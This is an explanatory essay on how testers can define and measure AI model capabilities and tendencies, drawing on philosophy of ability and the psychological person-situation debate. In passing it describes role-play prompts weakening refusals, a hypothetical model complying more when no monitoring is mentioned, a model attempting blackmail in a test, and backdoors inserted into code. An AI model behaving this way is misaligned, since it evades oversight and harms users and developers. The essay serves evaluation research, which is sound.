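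Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. It is also unclear how far a tester must reword a question before a memorised answer stops fitting. Where behaviour can't settle the matter, they suggest examining the model's internal computation. A chemistry tester would also have to compare the reagents and steps rather than the exact text, because a model that samples its text at random will word a synthesis route differently each time.

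### The protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into five steps:

1. Decide what the task and success consist of, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn each query into an input, run it through the model and record the output.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard every output that fails it.
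5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, conclude that it is capable of the task. If there is none, conclude that it is not.

Step 4 of this protocol would leave refusals out of the score, whereas Vals AI either counted Fable 5's refusals on science questions as failures or used another model's answers instead. Leaving them out measures the model's knowledge more fairly, but it introduces a bias if refusals are more common on the hardest questions. It also shrinks the sample. If a model attempts 10 questions out of 100 and gets 9 right, its success rate is 90 percent, but there is very little evidence for that rate. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

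Under the definition, a model is capable if it succeeds in at least one suitable set of conditions, but a tester can't try every set. A result of "not capable" in step 5 therefore means only that nobody has yet found conditions in which the model succeeds.

The protocol also affects comparisons between models, because the same prompt may hamper one model more than another. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under the conditions that suit it best. To exclude prompts that give the answer away, they would use the test of whether the model is trying to do the task. They also suggest that worked examples in the prompt make the model more likely to attempt the intended task, while asking for intermediate steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

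### Filters and refusals

Harding and Sharadin conclude that if a content filter blocked every harmful answer, the model would keep its generic ability to produce such answers but lack a "deployment-specific" one, and the model and filter together would lack the ability altogether. They describe the generic ability as masked, following Michael Fara (2008). On Fara's analysis, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has an ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if she has the disposition to do it when she tries to in those circumstances. Since dispositions can be masked, abilities can be too. A gymnast on a rocking boat still has the general ability to do handstands, even though she would fall if she tried one there.

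Refusal training needs a different explanation because it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, it makes the model try less often but doesn't change whether the model succeeds when it tries. Their reasons are that refusal training makes few changes compared with earlier training, that common methods penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, and that a little fine-tuning or a suitable prompt can undo its effect.

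### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin describe the case that is hardest for their own view. Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt, however adversarial, could get a model to attempt hate speech. They think we would then want to say that training had removed the capability. But it may be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and their definition would then imply that the capability remains. They are unsure whether this conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of "trying" is so minimal.

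The difficulty is greater if the conditional is only about outputs the model actually produces. A model that never tries a task never fails an attempt at it, so it would count as capable of everything it refuses, including chemistry it had never learned. UNIFORM, which never tries anything, would count as capable of every task. The conditional must therefore be about what *would* happen if the model tried, which the protocol can't observe once step 4 has discarded every output.

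Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the same objection to conditional accounts of human ability in the 1960s. Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they reminded him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to take one. Vetter and Jaster call such cases averted attempts, and add the example of Betty, who is in a coma. She would raise her arm if she tried, because she could try only if she were awake.

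Fara replied that nothing can have a disposition to respond to a condition it can't be in, so a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, and Betty has no disposition to raise her arm when she tries. Randolph Clarke objected that a nail surely doesn't stop a ball from being bouncy. His objection has less force for a refusal-trained model, where the obstacle is in the weights. But Fara's principle would also imply that a model behind a perfect input filter has no disposition to answer chemistry questions until a thief removes the filter, which is as odd as the conclusion about the ball.

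Kadri Vihvelin's reply is more useful to an evaluator. The coma may have disabled the mechanism that raises Betty's arm, in which case she lacks the ability. Or it may have left the mechanism intact and prevented her from trying, in which case whether we call her able depends on why we are asking. Vetter and Jaster object with a case where Betty keeps every mechanism she needs to add 279 and 315 in her head, but the coma prevents any thought from starting the process. In an important sense she still can't do the sum, because having an ability includes being able to start using it.

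Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues, who hold that someone can do X if there is a *practically available* action such that she would do X if she tried to perform that action. The action can be something other than X. For example, a model that never attempts a direct chemistry question might try to write a scene in which a chemist explains a synthesis, and produce a correct route along the way. If no available action has this result, the model lacks the capability, which is the conclusion Harding and Sharadin wanted.

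The repair depends on what "practically available" means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Mandelkern and colleagues don't try to define it independently of ability. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest using the probability of the outputs that would count as performing the action. This makes availability measurable, but it builds a tendency into the definition of a capability. If refusal training makes an action less likely, it also makes the action less available by this measure, so a very reluctant model looks less capable.

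Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, doubt that any conditional account of ability will succeed. They argue that the best recent ones face counterexamples and assume the ability to perform basic actions. They allow this assumption in a theory of what ability claims mean, but not in a theory of what abilities are. The assumption is therefore less of a problem for evaluators, who need correct verdicts about models more than an explanation of what ability is.

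In practice, whether a model "never tries" depends on which changes the tester may make. A model that doesn't answer under any prompt might still answer after fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned version as a different model, although they accept that very light fine-tuning can be indirect evidence about the original. A tester can therefore report that the model lacks the capability when only the prompt may vary, and leave open what someone with the weights could get it to do.

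### Three other definitions

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) use a simpler definition, which they call informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt can include an instruction to imitate a professional translator, but not a French–English dictionary. If a model possesses a capability but an auditor doesn't know a reasonable prompt that elicits it, the capability is hidden from that auditor.

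This definition does not refer to trying, and it excludes prompts that contain the answer. It is less explicit about shortcuts that come from the model itself, such as a memorised test set, which the tester has to catch by choosing representative inputs. Greenblatt and colleagues say their definition covers capabilities that someone could misuse through a programming interface, but not those that someone with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning.

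Voudouris and colleagues model both capabilities and tendencies with the probability of a behaviour, *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), where *v* is the behaviour, *π* the features of the context and *θ* the properties of the system. The tester varies the demands in *π* to measure a capability and the incentives in *π* to measure a tendency.

The answer is therefore a curve of success against difficulty, and turning it into a yes or no requires deciding how much success is enough. A model that always refuses fails at every level of difficulty, however capable it is in chemistry. To address this, Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating to the dangerous ones, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They concede that the main scientific challenge is finding demands that the harmless and dangerous tasks share.

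Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines capability in a way meant to help a developer make a decision. Because it has no precise way to separate skills from propensities, it treats a capability as an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. To estimate the bound, the developer tries to get the model's best possible performance on a similar task and extrapolates to the real risk. On this definition, the same weights can have a different "capability" in each deployment. A bound can also be correct but uninformative, as it would be if the developer assumed the worst about every model.

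### One model under four definitions

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about toxic syntheses, and it refuses them all. With a role-play prompt that contains no chemistry, it attempts 20 of the 100 and gets 16 right. On harmless syntheses, it solves 90 percent of the two-step problems and 60 percent of the six-step ones. Its developer sells it with a filter that blocks every toxic synthesis. The last column of the table covers the same case, except that no prompt can produce an attempt at a toxic synthesis.

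| Definition | The role-play prompt produces 20 attempts | No prompt produces an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Harding and Sharadin | Capable, if 16 out of 20 is reliable enough | Capable on the original definition if it would succeed by trying; not capable on the repaired one |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Not yet shown, since only 16 of 100 responses are good | Does not possess the capability |
| Voudouris and colleagues | A capability curve from the harmless tasks, and a separate tendency to attempt that varies with framing | The same capability curve, with no attempts under any framing tested |
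| Redwood Research | Close to zero for the filtered product; high for published weights | The same, if fine-tuning could remove the refusals |

In the original case, Harding and Sharadin disagree with Greenblatt and colleagues because they divide the same 16 correct answers by different totals. For a dangerous capability, dividing by the number of attempts is more informative. Refusals are easy to recognise, so an attacker can ignore them and keep asking until the model attempts an answer, and about four in five of those attempts will be correct. Dividing by all 100 questions would be more useful to a customer who wants to know how often the model will help.

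If no prompt gets the model to attempt the task, the disagreement is about what else may be changed to get an attempt. Greenblatt and colleagues allow only the prompt to change, but a bound on the risk of publishing the weights has to allow for further training. Voudouris and colleagues derive their curve from the harmless tasks, so the lack of attempts doesn't change it. Its accuracy for toxic syntheses therefore depends on the assumption that they are difficult in the same ways as the harmless tasks.

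A tester can avoid most of these disputes by reporting the attempt rate and the success rate among attempts separately, along with the system and the conditions. For this model, the tester would report that the weights without the filter attempted none of the questions when asked plainly and 20 percent under role-play, and that 80 percent of the attempts succeeded. The success rate under role-play is enough to support a claim about capability, which needs only one suitable set of conditions. A claim that the model tends to refuse is harder to support, since role-play alone lowered the refusal rate from 100 to 80 percent.

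## Do tendencies hold across situations? The debate over human traits, applied to models

A model that refuses less often under role-play than when asked plainly doesn't have a single refusal rate. Psychologists had the same difficulty when they tried to describe people as honest or kind, because behaviour in one situation was a poor guide to behaviour in the next. They argued for decades about what to conclude from this, and their argument, known as the person-situation debate, bears on any claim that a model "tends to" do something.

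### Honest in one place, dishonest in another

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and published the results in 1928. According to *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973), they found that someone who was honest in one situation was not especially likely to be honest in another. The average correlation between two tests of deceit was a little over 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that whichever of two randomly chosen children is more honest on one test will also be more honest on another about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

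Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reported similar results for many other traits. Correlations between a personality questionnaire and behaviour were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Many readers concluded that people have no lasting characteristics and that situations explain everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) quotes Mischel's 1973 complaint that they had misunderstood the book. Mischel had wanted psychologists to study situations as each person perceives them, which allows for many differences between people.

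Darley and Batson's experiment used 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each had to walk to a neighbouring building to record a short talk. Some were asked to talk about careers for seminary students, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a beaten man after two religious officials have passed him by. An assistant told some students that they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway who coughed twice and groaned.

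Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered some help, compared with 45 percent of those sent straight over and 10 percent of those who were late. Students about to speak on the parable helped more often than the rest (53 percent compared with 29 percent), but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Three measures of religiosity from earlier questionnaires did not predict who would help.

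The percentages come from small groups (5 students out of 8, 10 out of 22 and 1 out of 10). Each student also faced the test only once, so nobody knows how helpful any of them usually was. And the effect of hurry is smaller than it looks. Its correlation with helping is 0.37, not far above the correlations that had made traits seem weak. David Funder and Daniel Ozer pointed out in 1983 that several famous effects of situations are about this size. Neither traits nor situations predict a single act very well, so the low correlations for traits don't show that only situations matter.

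### Broad traits and local ones

The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in papers from 1999 onwards, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), used such experiments to argue against virtue ethics, the approach to morality that starts from traits such as courage and compassion. Doris distinguishes stability from consistency. A trait is stable if the person behaves the same way when the same kind of situation recurs. It is consistent if the behaviour carries over to different situations, so that a temperate person is moderate at restaurants, at parties and alone at home. Harman and Doris did not dispute stability. They argued that if most people were consistently compassionate, experiments would show it, and that the experiments don't. Doris thinks people do have "local" traits, which hold only in a narrow range of situations.

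Critics of the idea that people have stable traits were most impressed by how trivial a detail could change behavior. Isen and Levin reported in 1972 that 88 percent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 percent of those who hadn't. Others have had trouble replicating this result. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65 percent of participants obeyed an authority figure up to what they took to be a lethal electric shock. In another, two authority figures contradicted each other, and participants stopped almost at once.

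One reply is that varied behaviour can come from a steady concern. A brave person sometimes fights and sometimes runs, and the hurried seminarians were on their way to help the experimenter, who was waiting for them. Darley and Batson thought that the conflict between helping him and helping the man they passed, rather than callousness, could explain why some did not stop. But it doesn't explain the students who realised only later that the man might need help. The reply also doesn't fit the dime experiment, since nobody would give not having found a dime as a reason for not helping. Other defenders of virtue ethics accept the evidence and answer that Plato and Aristotle thought virtue was rare.

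Some critics doubt that laboratory experiments resemble ordinary life. Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 street-camera recordings of aggressive incidents and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them. However, an average of 16 bystanders were present, and fewer than four of them intervened. Harman had also argued that everyday talk of character rests on the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of attributing behaviour to a person's character while ignoring the situation. Steve Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that there are good reasons to doubt that the error pervades ordinary judgements. Testers can still make this error with models, for example by calling a model deceptive after reading one alarming transcript, without considering what the prompt contributed.

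The two sides disagree about how broad a person's traits are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* explains that neither Harman nor Doris denies that traits exist, and that all the main parties accept that behaviour depends on the person and the situation together.

### What averaging recovers

In 1979, Seymour Epstein answered that psychologists had been trying to predict single acts, and that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one arithmetic problem is a poor measure of a pupil's mathematical ability. He argued that an average over many acts would be a much better measure.

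The Spearman–Brown formula, which is older than any of these experiments, gives the size of the gain. Suppose that behaviour in any two single situations correlates at *r*. An average over *k* situations will then correlate with an average over another *k* situations of the same sort at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 20, this is 4 / 4.8, or 0.83. In one situation, a fifth of the variation between people comes from their general level on the trait, and the rest is specific to the situation. Averaging over 20 situations leaves the general part at 0.2 and cuts the specific part from 0.8 to 0.04, so the general level accounts for 0.2 / 0.24, or 0.83, of the remaining variation.

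The same reasoning shows how well an average predicts behaviour in one new situation, and here the gain is much smaller.

| Situations averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with a single new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Even an average over an unlimited number of situations would reach only 0.45 in the last column. Averaging therefore makes it defensible to call a child honest on the whole, but it doesn't make it much easier to predict whether that child will cheat on a particular day. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare such averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but it isn't enough to forecast the weather on a given day.

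The formula also assumes that the new situations are like the old ones. A tester who averages a model's honesty over 20 customer-service prompts may get a reliable score for customer service, but that score doesn't cover the model's honesty when it works alone for a day on a company's code.

### If this situation, then that behaviour

Mischel and Shoda think averaging across situations discards some of what is most distinctive about a person. Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. The researchers picked five situations that recurred across the camp's activities: another child teasing or threatening the child, another child making a friendly approach, and an adult giving praise, a warning or a time-out. For each situation, they calculated how far a child's behaviour was above or below the norm. They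 then compared each child's pattern across the situations in two separate sets of observations. If a trait were only a general level of behaviour, the remaining variation across situations would be noise, and the two patterns would not correlate.

The patterns correlated at 0.47 on average for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning but not when another child was friendly, while a second child was most aggressive when another child was friendly and not particularly so after a warning. Two such children could have the same average. These correlations are also modest, and each pattern has only five points, but they would be unlikely if the variation were only error.

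Whether a tendency appears to hold depends heavily on which situations are compared. Earlier studies had compared places and activities, such as the playground and the dining hall. Mischel and Shoda's team first asked children and staff to describe other campers, and noted the conditions they attached, such as that a boy acted a certain way when teased about his glasses. A language model's behavior may likewise depend less on a broad setting, such as "coding task", than on whether the user has already stated an opinion.

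If-then patterns may also explain why people feel more consistent than the experiments suggest. At Carleton College, researchers repeatedly observed 63 students in situations that called for conscientiousness. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their if-then patterns were much more stable, with a correlation near 0.5 compared with almost zero for the others. This doesn't prove that people have broad virtues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Harman and Doris could accept most of the theory.

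In 2001, William Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of momentary states, which includes both a person's average behavior and how much it varies. An extravert is more extraverted on average but is still quiet at times. Fleeson had people report several times a day, over a period of weeks, how they were behaving at that moment. A typical person acted in both introverted and extraverted ways within a short time, yet each person's average was very stable, and so was the amount by which their behavior varied.

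Suppose a model flatters users in 2 percent of conversations about arithmetic and 60 percent of conversations about the users' own poems. If the two topics are equally common, the average of 31 percent correctly estimates how often the model flatters users overall, but it doesn't match the rate for either topic. A developer who wants to fix the problem needs the if-then pattern, which is how often the model flatters users when they bring each topic.

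### Giving models personality tests

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Because a model's answers shift with the wording of the prompt, they used 1,250 combinations of a short biography, an instruction and a way of presenting the answers. For GPT-4o, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.90. For the base versions of Llama 2, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was about zero.

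The researchers also told models to adopt a trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and to write social media posts in that character. A program then rated the personality expressed in the posts. Across four models, these ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

That comparison favors the models, because the same character description preceded both the questionnaire and the request for posts, and the assigned characters were probably more extreme than an ordinary group of people. The result shows that a model can keep to an assigned character in two kinds of writing, but not that it has tendencies of its own or that they would appear outside self-description.

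Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared how language models describe themselves with the choices they make. Twelve instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks included a card game that measured risk-taking and moral dilemmas that tested whether a model would drop its first answer when the user disagreed. The researchers repeated each measurement 27 times, using three prompts, three levels of randomness and three runs of each combination.

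The models' self-reports predicted their behaviour poorly. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those went in the direction that research on people would predict, where guessing would give 50. The largest Qwen model, at 82 percent, was the only one that clearly beat chance. Mark Alfano argues that telling people they have a virtue, such as generosity, can help create it in them. In these models, an instruction to be agreeable sharply raised self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on whether they gave in to the user.

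This finding calls for some caution. Part of the analysis compared runs of the same model, whereas human studies compare different people. If a model's self-report barely changes between runs, there is little variation for its behaviour to track, even though two models could differ in both self-report and behaviour. A self-report might also predict a model's behaviour in a way that has no human parallel. Finally, the study left out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

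In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between models' stated preferences and their choices depends heavily on which answers the tester allows. They asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values from a list of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by these stated preferences. They also ranked the values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, known as revealed preferences. When the models always had to pick a side, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model.

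The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, but still forced a choice in the dilemmas. The correlations rose sharply, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. When the researchers allowed those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models.

The figures moved, even though the models were the same, because the scoring leaves out neutral answers. In the stated preferences, this removes comparisons on which a model has no firm view. In the dilemmas, it can remove most of the data, since some models gave a neutral answer nearly every time. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated values are empty. If a model's priorities follow an if-then pattern, "depends" is the accurate answer, and the scoring discards it.

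Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its prompt before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the model's choices match the ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

### Weak, narrow or easily changed

Han and colleagues conclude that current training shapes a model's outputs rather than its dispositions. But a steady pattern of answers to questionnaires is itself a disposition in the philosophers' sense. The study's results suggest that this disposition is narrow and doesn't extend to card games.

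People who call a tendency "shallow" may mean that it is narrow in this way, that it is weak (infrequent even where conditions favour it), or that it is easy to change. A tendency can have one of these properties without the others. A model might insult users every time a prompt contains a certain code word and never otherwise. That tendency is extremely narrow but not weak, and it may be hard to train away. Flattery might appear in 3 percent of conversations on every subject and survive repeated retraining, which makes it weak but broad and hard to change. Refusal could persist under every prompt a tester tries and still disappear after brief fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* summarised experiments on this last kind of shallowness.

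Evidence that a tendency is narrow is easily mistaken for evidence that it has changed. When role-play lowers a model's refusal rate, it shows that the tendency to refuse is narrower than it seemed. The tendency hasn't changed, because the same model would still refuse every request made without the role-play. Similarly, being late made seminarians less likely to help a stranger but didn't change their character. Fine-tuning, unlike role-play, can test how easily the tendency changes.

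Which kind matters depends on who will have the model. Even a weak tendency is serious in a popular product, since a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand will occur about a thousand times in a million conversations. A safety tendency that holds in only a few situations will soon fail if customers can write their own system prompts. A developer about to publish the weights mainly needs to know how little training would remove the tendency.

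### One success and one failure

Situationist evidence weakens claims about capabilities less than claims about tendencies, because on Harding and Sharadin's definition one suitable set of conditions is enough to establish a capability. The 10 percent helping rate among the seminarians who were late doesn't show that the rest were unable to stop. Similarly, one workable synthesis route can show that a model is capable of producing one, even after fifty failures. For a tendency, the occasions when the behaviour doesn't happen count as much as those when it does, so one honest answer among fifty lies doesn't show that a model tends to be honest. Capabilities and tendencies also relate differently to success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* models more of a capability as always helping, whereas either too much or too little of a tendency can do harm.

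Even when a model's success isn't due to luck or recitation, it shows only that the model can do that particular task. "This model can do chemistry" is as broad a claim as "this person is honest", and a model that can plan two-step syntheses may fail at six-step ones. Doubts about broad traits apply equally to broad capabilities, although an attacker may need only a narrow capability.

If a model commits a harmful act once during a test, such as attempting blackmail, its probability of doing so under those conditions isn't zero. One instance doesn't establish the rate, but it may justify precautions if the act is dangerous enough.

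### Where a model is unlike a person

Darley and Batson could send each student past the doorway only once, because afterwards he knew about the deception. They also had to discard the data of four students who had become suspicious. A model may also recognise a test, but a tester can return it to exactly the same state and repeat the same prompt a thousand times. If it lies in 300 of the runs, its rate of lying in that situation is about 30 percent, give or take 3 points. Psychologists can rarely repeat a test this way, so it is harder for them to separate chance from the effect of the situation.

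However, running one prompt a thousand times tests the model in only one situation, so it can't replace testing the 20 different situations in the Spearman–Brown example. If the tester switches off random sampling, as Mahajan and colleagues did, further runs normally add no information, because the model should give the same answer each time.

The main statistic in the human debate is the correlation across situations, which measures whether those who rank high in one situation also rank high in another. For many safety questions, this is the wrong statistic. Suppose that every model in a test refused about 99 percent of dangerous requests in every situation. The models would hardly differ, so the correlation could be close to zero even though they all had a strong and broad tendency to refuse. A tester who needs to know about one model should look at how often it shows the behavior in each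 situation.

The most awkward difference between people and models is that one set of weights can play many characters. Serapio-García and colleagues treated each of their 1,250 prompt combinations as a separate respondent, much as a psychologist treats separate people. Anyone describing a model's trait therefore has to specify whether it belongs to the weights or to a particular character. A character that a company sets up with a standing prompt may have stable tendencies that matter to the company's customers. The weights have different tendencies, such as how readily the model adopts a given character and which one appears when the prompt assigns none. Anyone who can write the prompt can replace the character, so a test of one character's honesty is weak evidence about the next one's. People play parts too, but unlike an actor's pretend poisoning, what a model writes in character can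 have real effects, such as giving the user a correct synthesis route.

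## Measuring a tendency

To measure a tendency that changes with the situation, a tester has to find out which features of the situation raise or lower its rate, and by how much. Voudouris and colleagues describe a procedure for this. The tester chooses a system and the features that seem likely to affect the behaviour, puts each feature on a scale, and varies the features while keeping the system unchanged. The tester then estimates the probability of the behaviour as a function of those features, which gives a response curve, or a surface if several features vary at once.

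Their example is honesty under pressure. The features are how far the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user's position seems, and whether anything in the prompt suggests monitoring. None of these makes an answer harder to write, but each may change the model's inclination to write it. They would score whether the model gives procedural advice that its rules disallow. This is an odd measure of honesty, since a model can be honest whether it helps or refuses, and "compliance under pressure" would be a better name.

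Suppose a tester varies two of these features, runs 200 conversations for each combination, and finds that the model gives the disallowed advice at these rates:

| User's moral justification | Prompt mentions monitoring | Prompt doesn't mention monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| Moderate | 1% | 8% |
| Strong | 3% | 24% |

The overall average is about 6 percent, but it is less useful than the finding that justification has little effect when the prompt mentions monitoring and a large effect when it doesn't. A tester who mentioned monitoring in every prompt would have measured a rate of just over 1 percent. The table shows an if-then pattern like those of the children at the summer camp, except that the tester chose and ordered the situations.

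Voudouris and colleagues want the tester to set the scales before testing. If the tester called a justification "strong" because it had persuaded the model, strong justifications would work by definition, and the curve couldn't be used to predict the effect of a new justification. They concede that there is no mature theory of which features matter for language models. They compare this to early thermometry, where researchers made progress with mistaken theories of heat because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. A tester can still leave out an important feature and be unable to tell from the finished curve that it is missing.

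### The case against benchmarks and red-teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually with one overall score. Voudouris and colleagues compare using one to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight indicators into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five respond, so the temperature is recorded as "62.5 percent". Hotter tea would raise the score, but so could a different choice of indicators. Similarly, a flattery score averaged over whatever prompts were convenient depends partly on which prompts were chosen. Voudouris and colleagues also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which nearly half targeted something with a contested or missing definition, and fewer than one in six used statistical tests to support comparisons.

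In red-teaming, people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Voudouris and colleagues object that this samples only the tiny fraction of possible situations that the attackers think of. A successful attack doesn't show whether the model misbehaves only under contrived provocation or in many ordinary situations too, and a failed attack doesn't show how close the model came to misbehaving.

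These objections to red-teaming are right about measurement, but red-teaming is still useful for finding out what to measure. A response curve covers only the features the tester thought of, and a red team can discover others. If attackers find that role-play weakens refusals, the tester can then vary role-play too. Real attackers also search for the worst case, so for a product open to anyone, the rate under a good attack may matter more than the rate in ordinary conversation.

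Large-scale red-teaming can also produce rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes results from a competition in November 2026. Attackers succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. These rates depend on the attackers' skill and persistence, so they allow a comparison between models that faced similar attackers but don't predict what would happen with a different group.

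### Too much and too little

For many tasks, a model can fail by having either too much or too little of a tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A model that is slightly too risk-averse takes the certain $10, and an extremely reckless one takes the 1 percent chance of $500.

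The paper's two-sided logistic model gives each task, or item, a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*. A model whose tendency *θ* lies between them will probably succeed. The formula is

*P*(success) = *A* · σ(*a*′(*θ* − *L*)) · σ(*a*′(*U* − *θ*)),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first σ term rises as the tendency passes the lower limit, and the second falls as it passes the upper limit. Their product is a hill with its peak midway between the limits.

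The remaining terms adjust the shape of the hill. If *r* is half the distance between the limits and *a* is the chosen slope, then

*a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1 and *A* = 1 / σ(*a*′*r*)².

Consider an item with limits of −1 and 1 and a slope of 1. Here *r* is 1, so the adjusted slope *a*′ is e, or about 2.72, and *A* is about 1.14. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Model's tendency *θ* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
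|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.07 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

Without either adjustment, the peak would be only 0.53, so even a model with the ideal tendency would fail almost half the time. Multiplying the curve by a constant would raise the peak to 1, but it would also give a model at either limit an 82 percent chance of success. Success should be about as likely as failure at the limits, so the formula also steepens the slope when the limits are close together.

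The usual capability curve is a special case of this model. More capability never hurts, so a capability item has no upper limit. As *U* grows without bound, the second σ term and *A* both approach 1, and *a*′ approaches *a*. The formula becomes σ(*a*(*θ* − *L*)), the standard curve in which success becomes more likely as capability rises above the item's difficulty. Removing the lower limit instead gives a falling curve, which suits a tendency that only does harm.

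An item's limits depend on the incentives it offers. Suppose a language model prefers red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does so, and the item therefore has a higher upper limit. A model's position on the scale, from −3 to +3, thus reflects how much incentive it takes to override its preference. To estimate that position, the researchers give the model many items with different limits and find the value of *θ* that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable.

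They did this for four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Each tendency had about 250 multiple-choice questions, which were easy so that failures would seldom come from a lack of capability. The twelve models came from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families and from OpenAI. The researchers tested each model without a system prompt, and then with seven prompts that asked for anything from an extreme bias in one direction to an extreme bias in the other.

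Most models' scores moved as instructed, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the requested and measured levels. The correlation was only 0.41 for one Qwen model on risk and 0.12 for Nemotron on extraversion. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is close to the reckless end of the scale. As with assigned characters, each score therefore describes a model under a particular prompt.

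The researchers also tested whether tendencies help to predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions with accompanying text. The text didn't answer half of the questions, so a model inclined to overreach would fail on that half. One predictor used ratings of the 18 capabilities each question demanded, and another also used a rating for ultracrepidarianism. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Adding the ultracrepidarianism rating raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689 for models with a neutral prompt, and by similar amounts for models with a biased one.

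On six existing benchmarks, adding three tendencies raised the same measure by 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it hadn't seen, and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 when it had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. These gains are small, but they support the claim that tendencies carry some information that capabilities don't, at least for question-answering. The paper predicts that tendencies will matter more when models act on their own for long periods, but doesn't test this.

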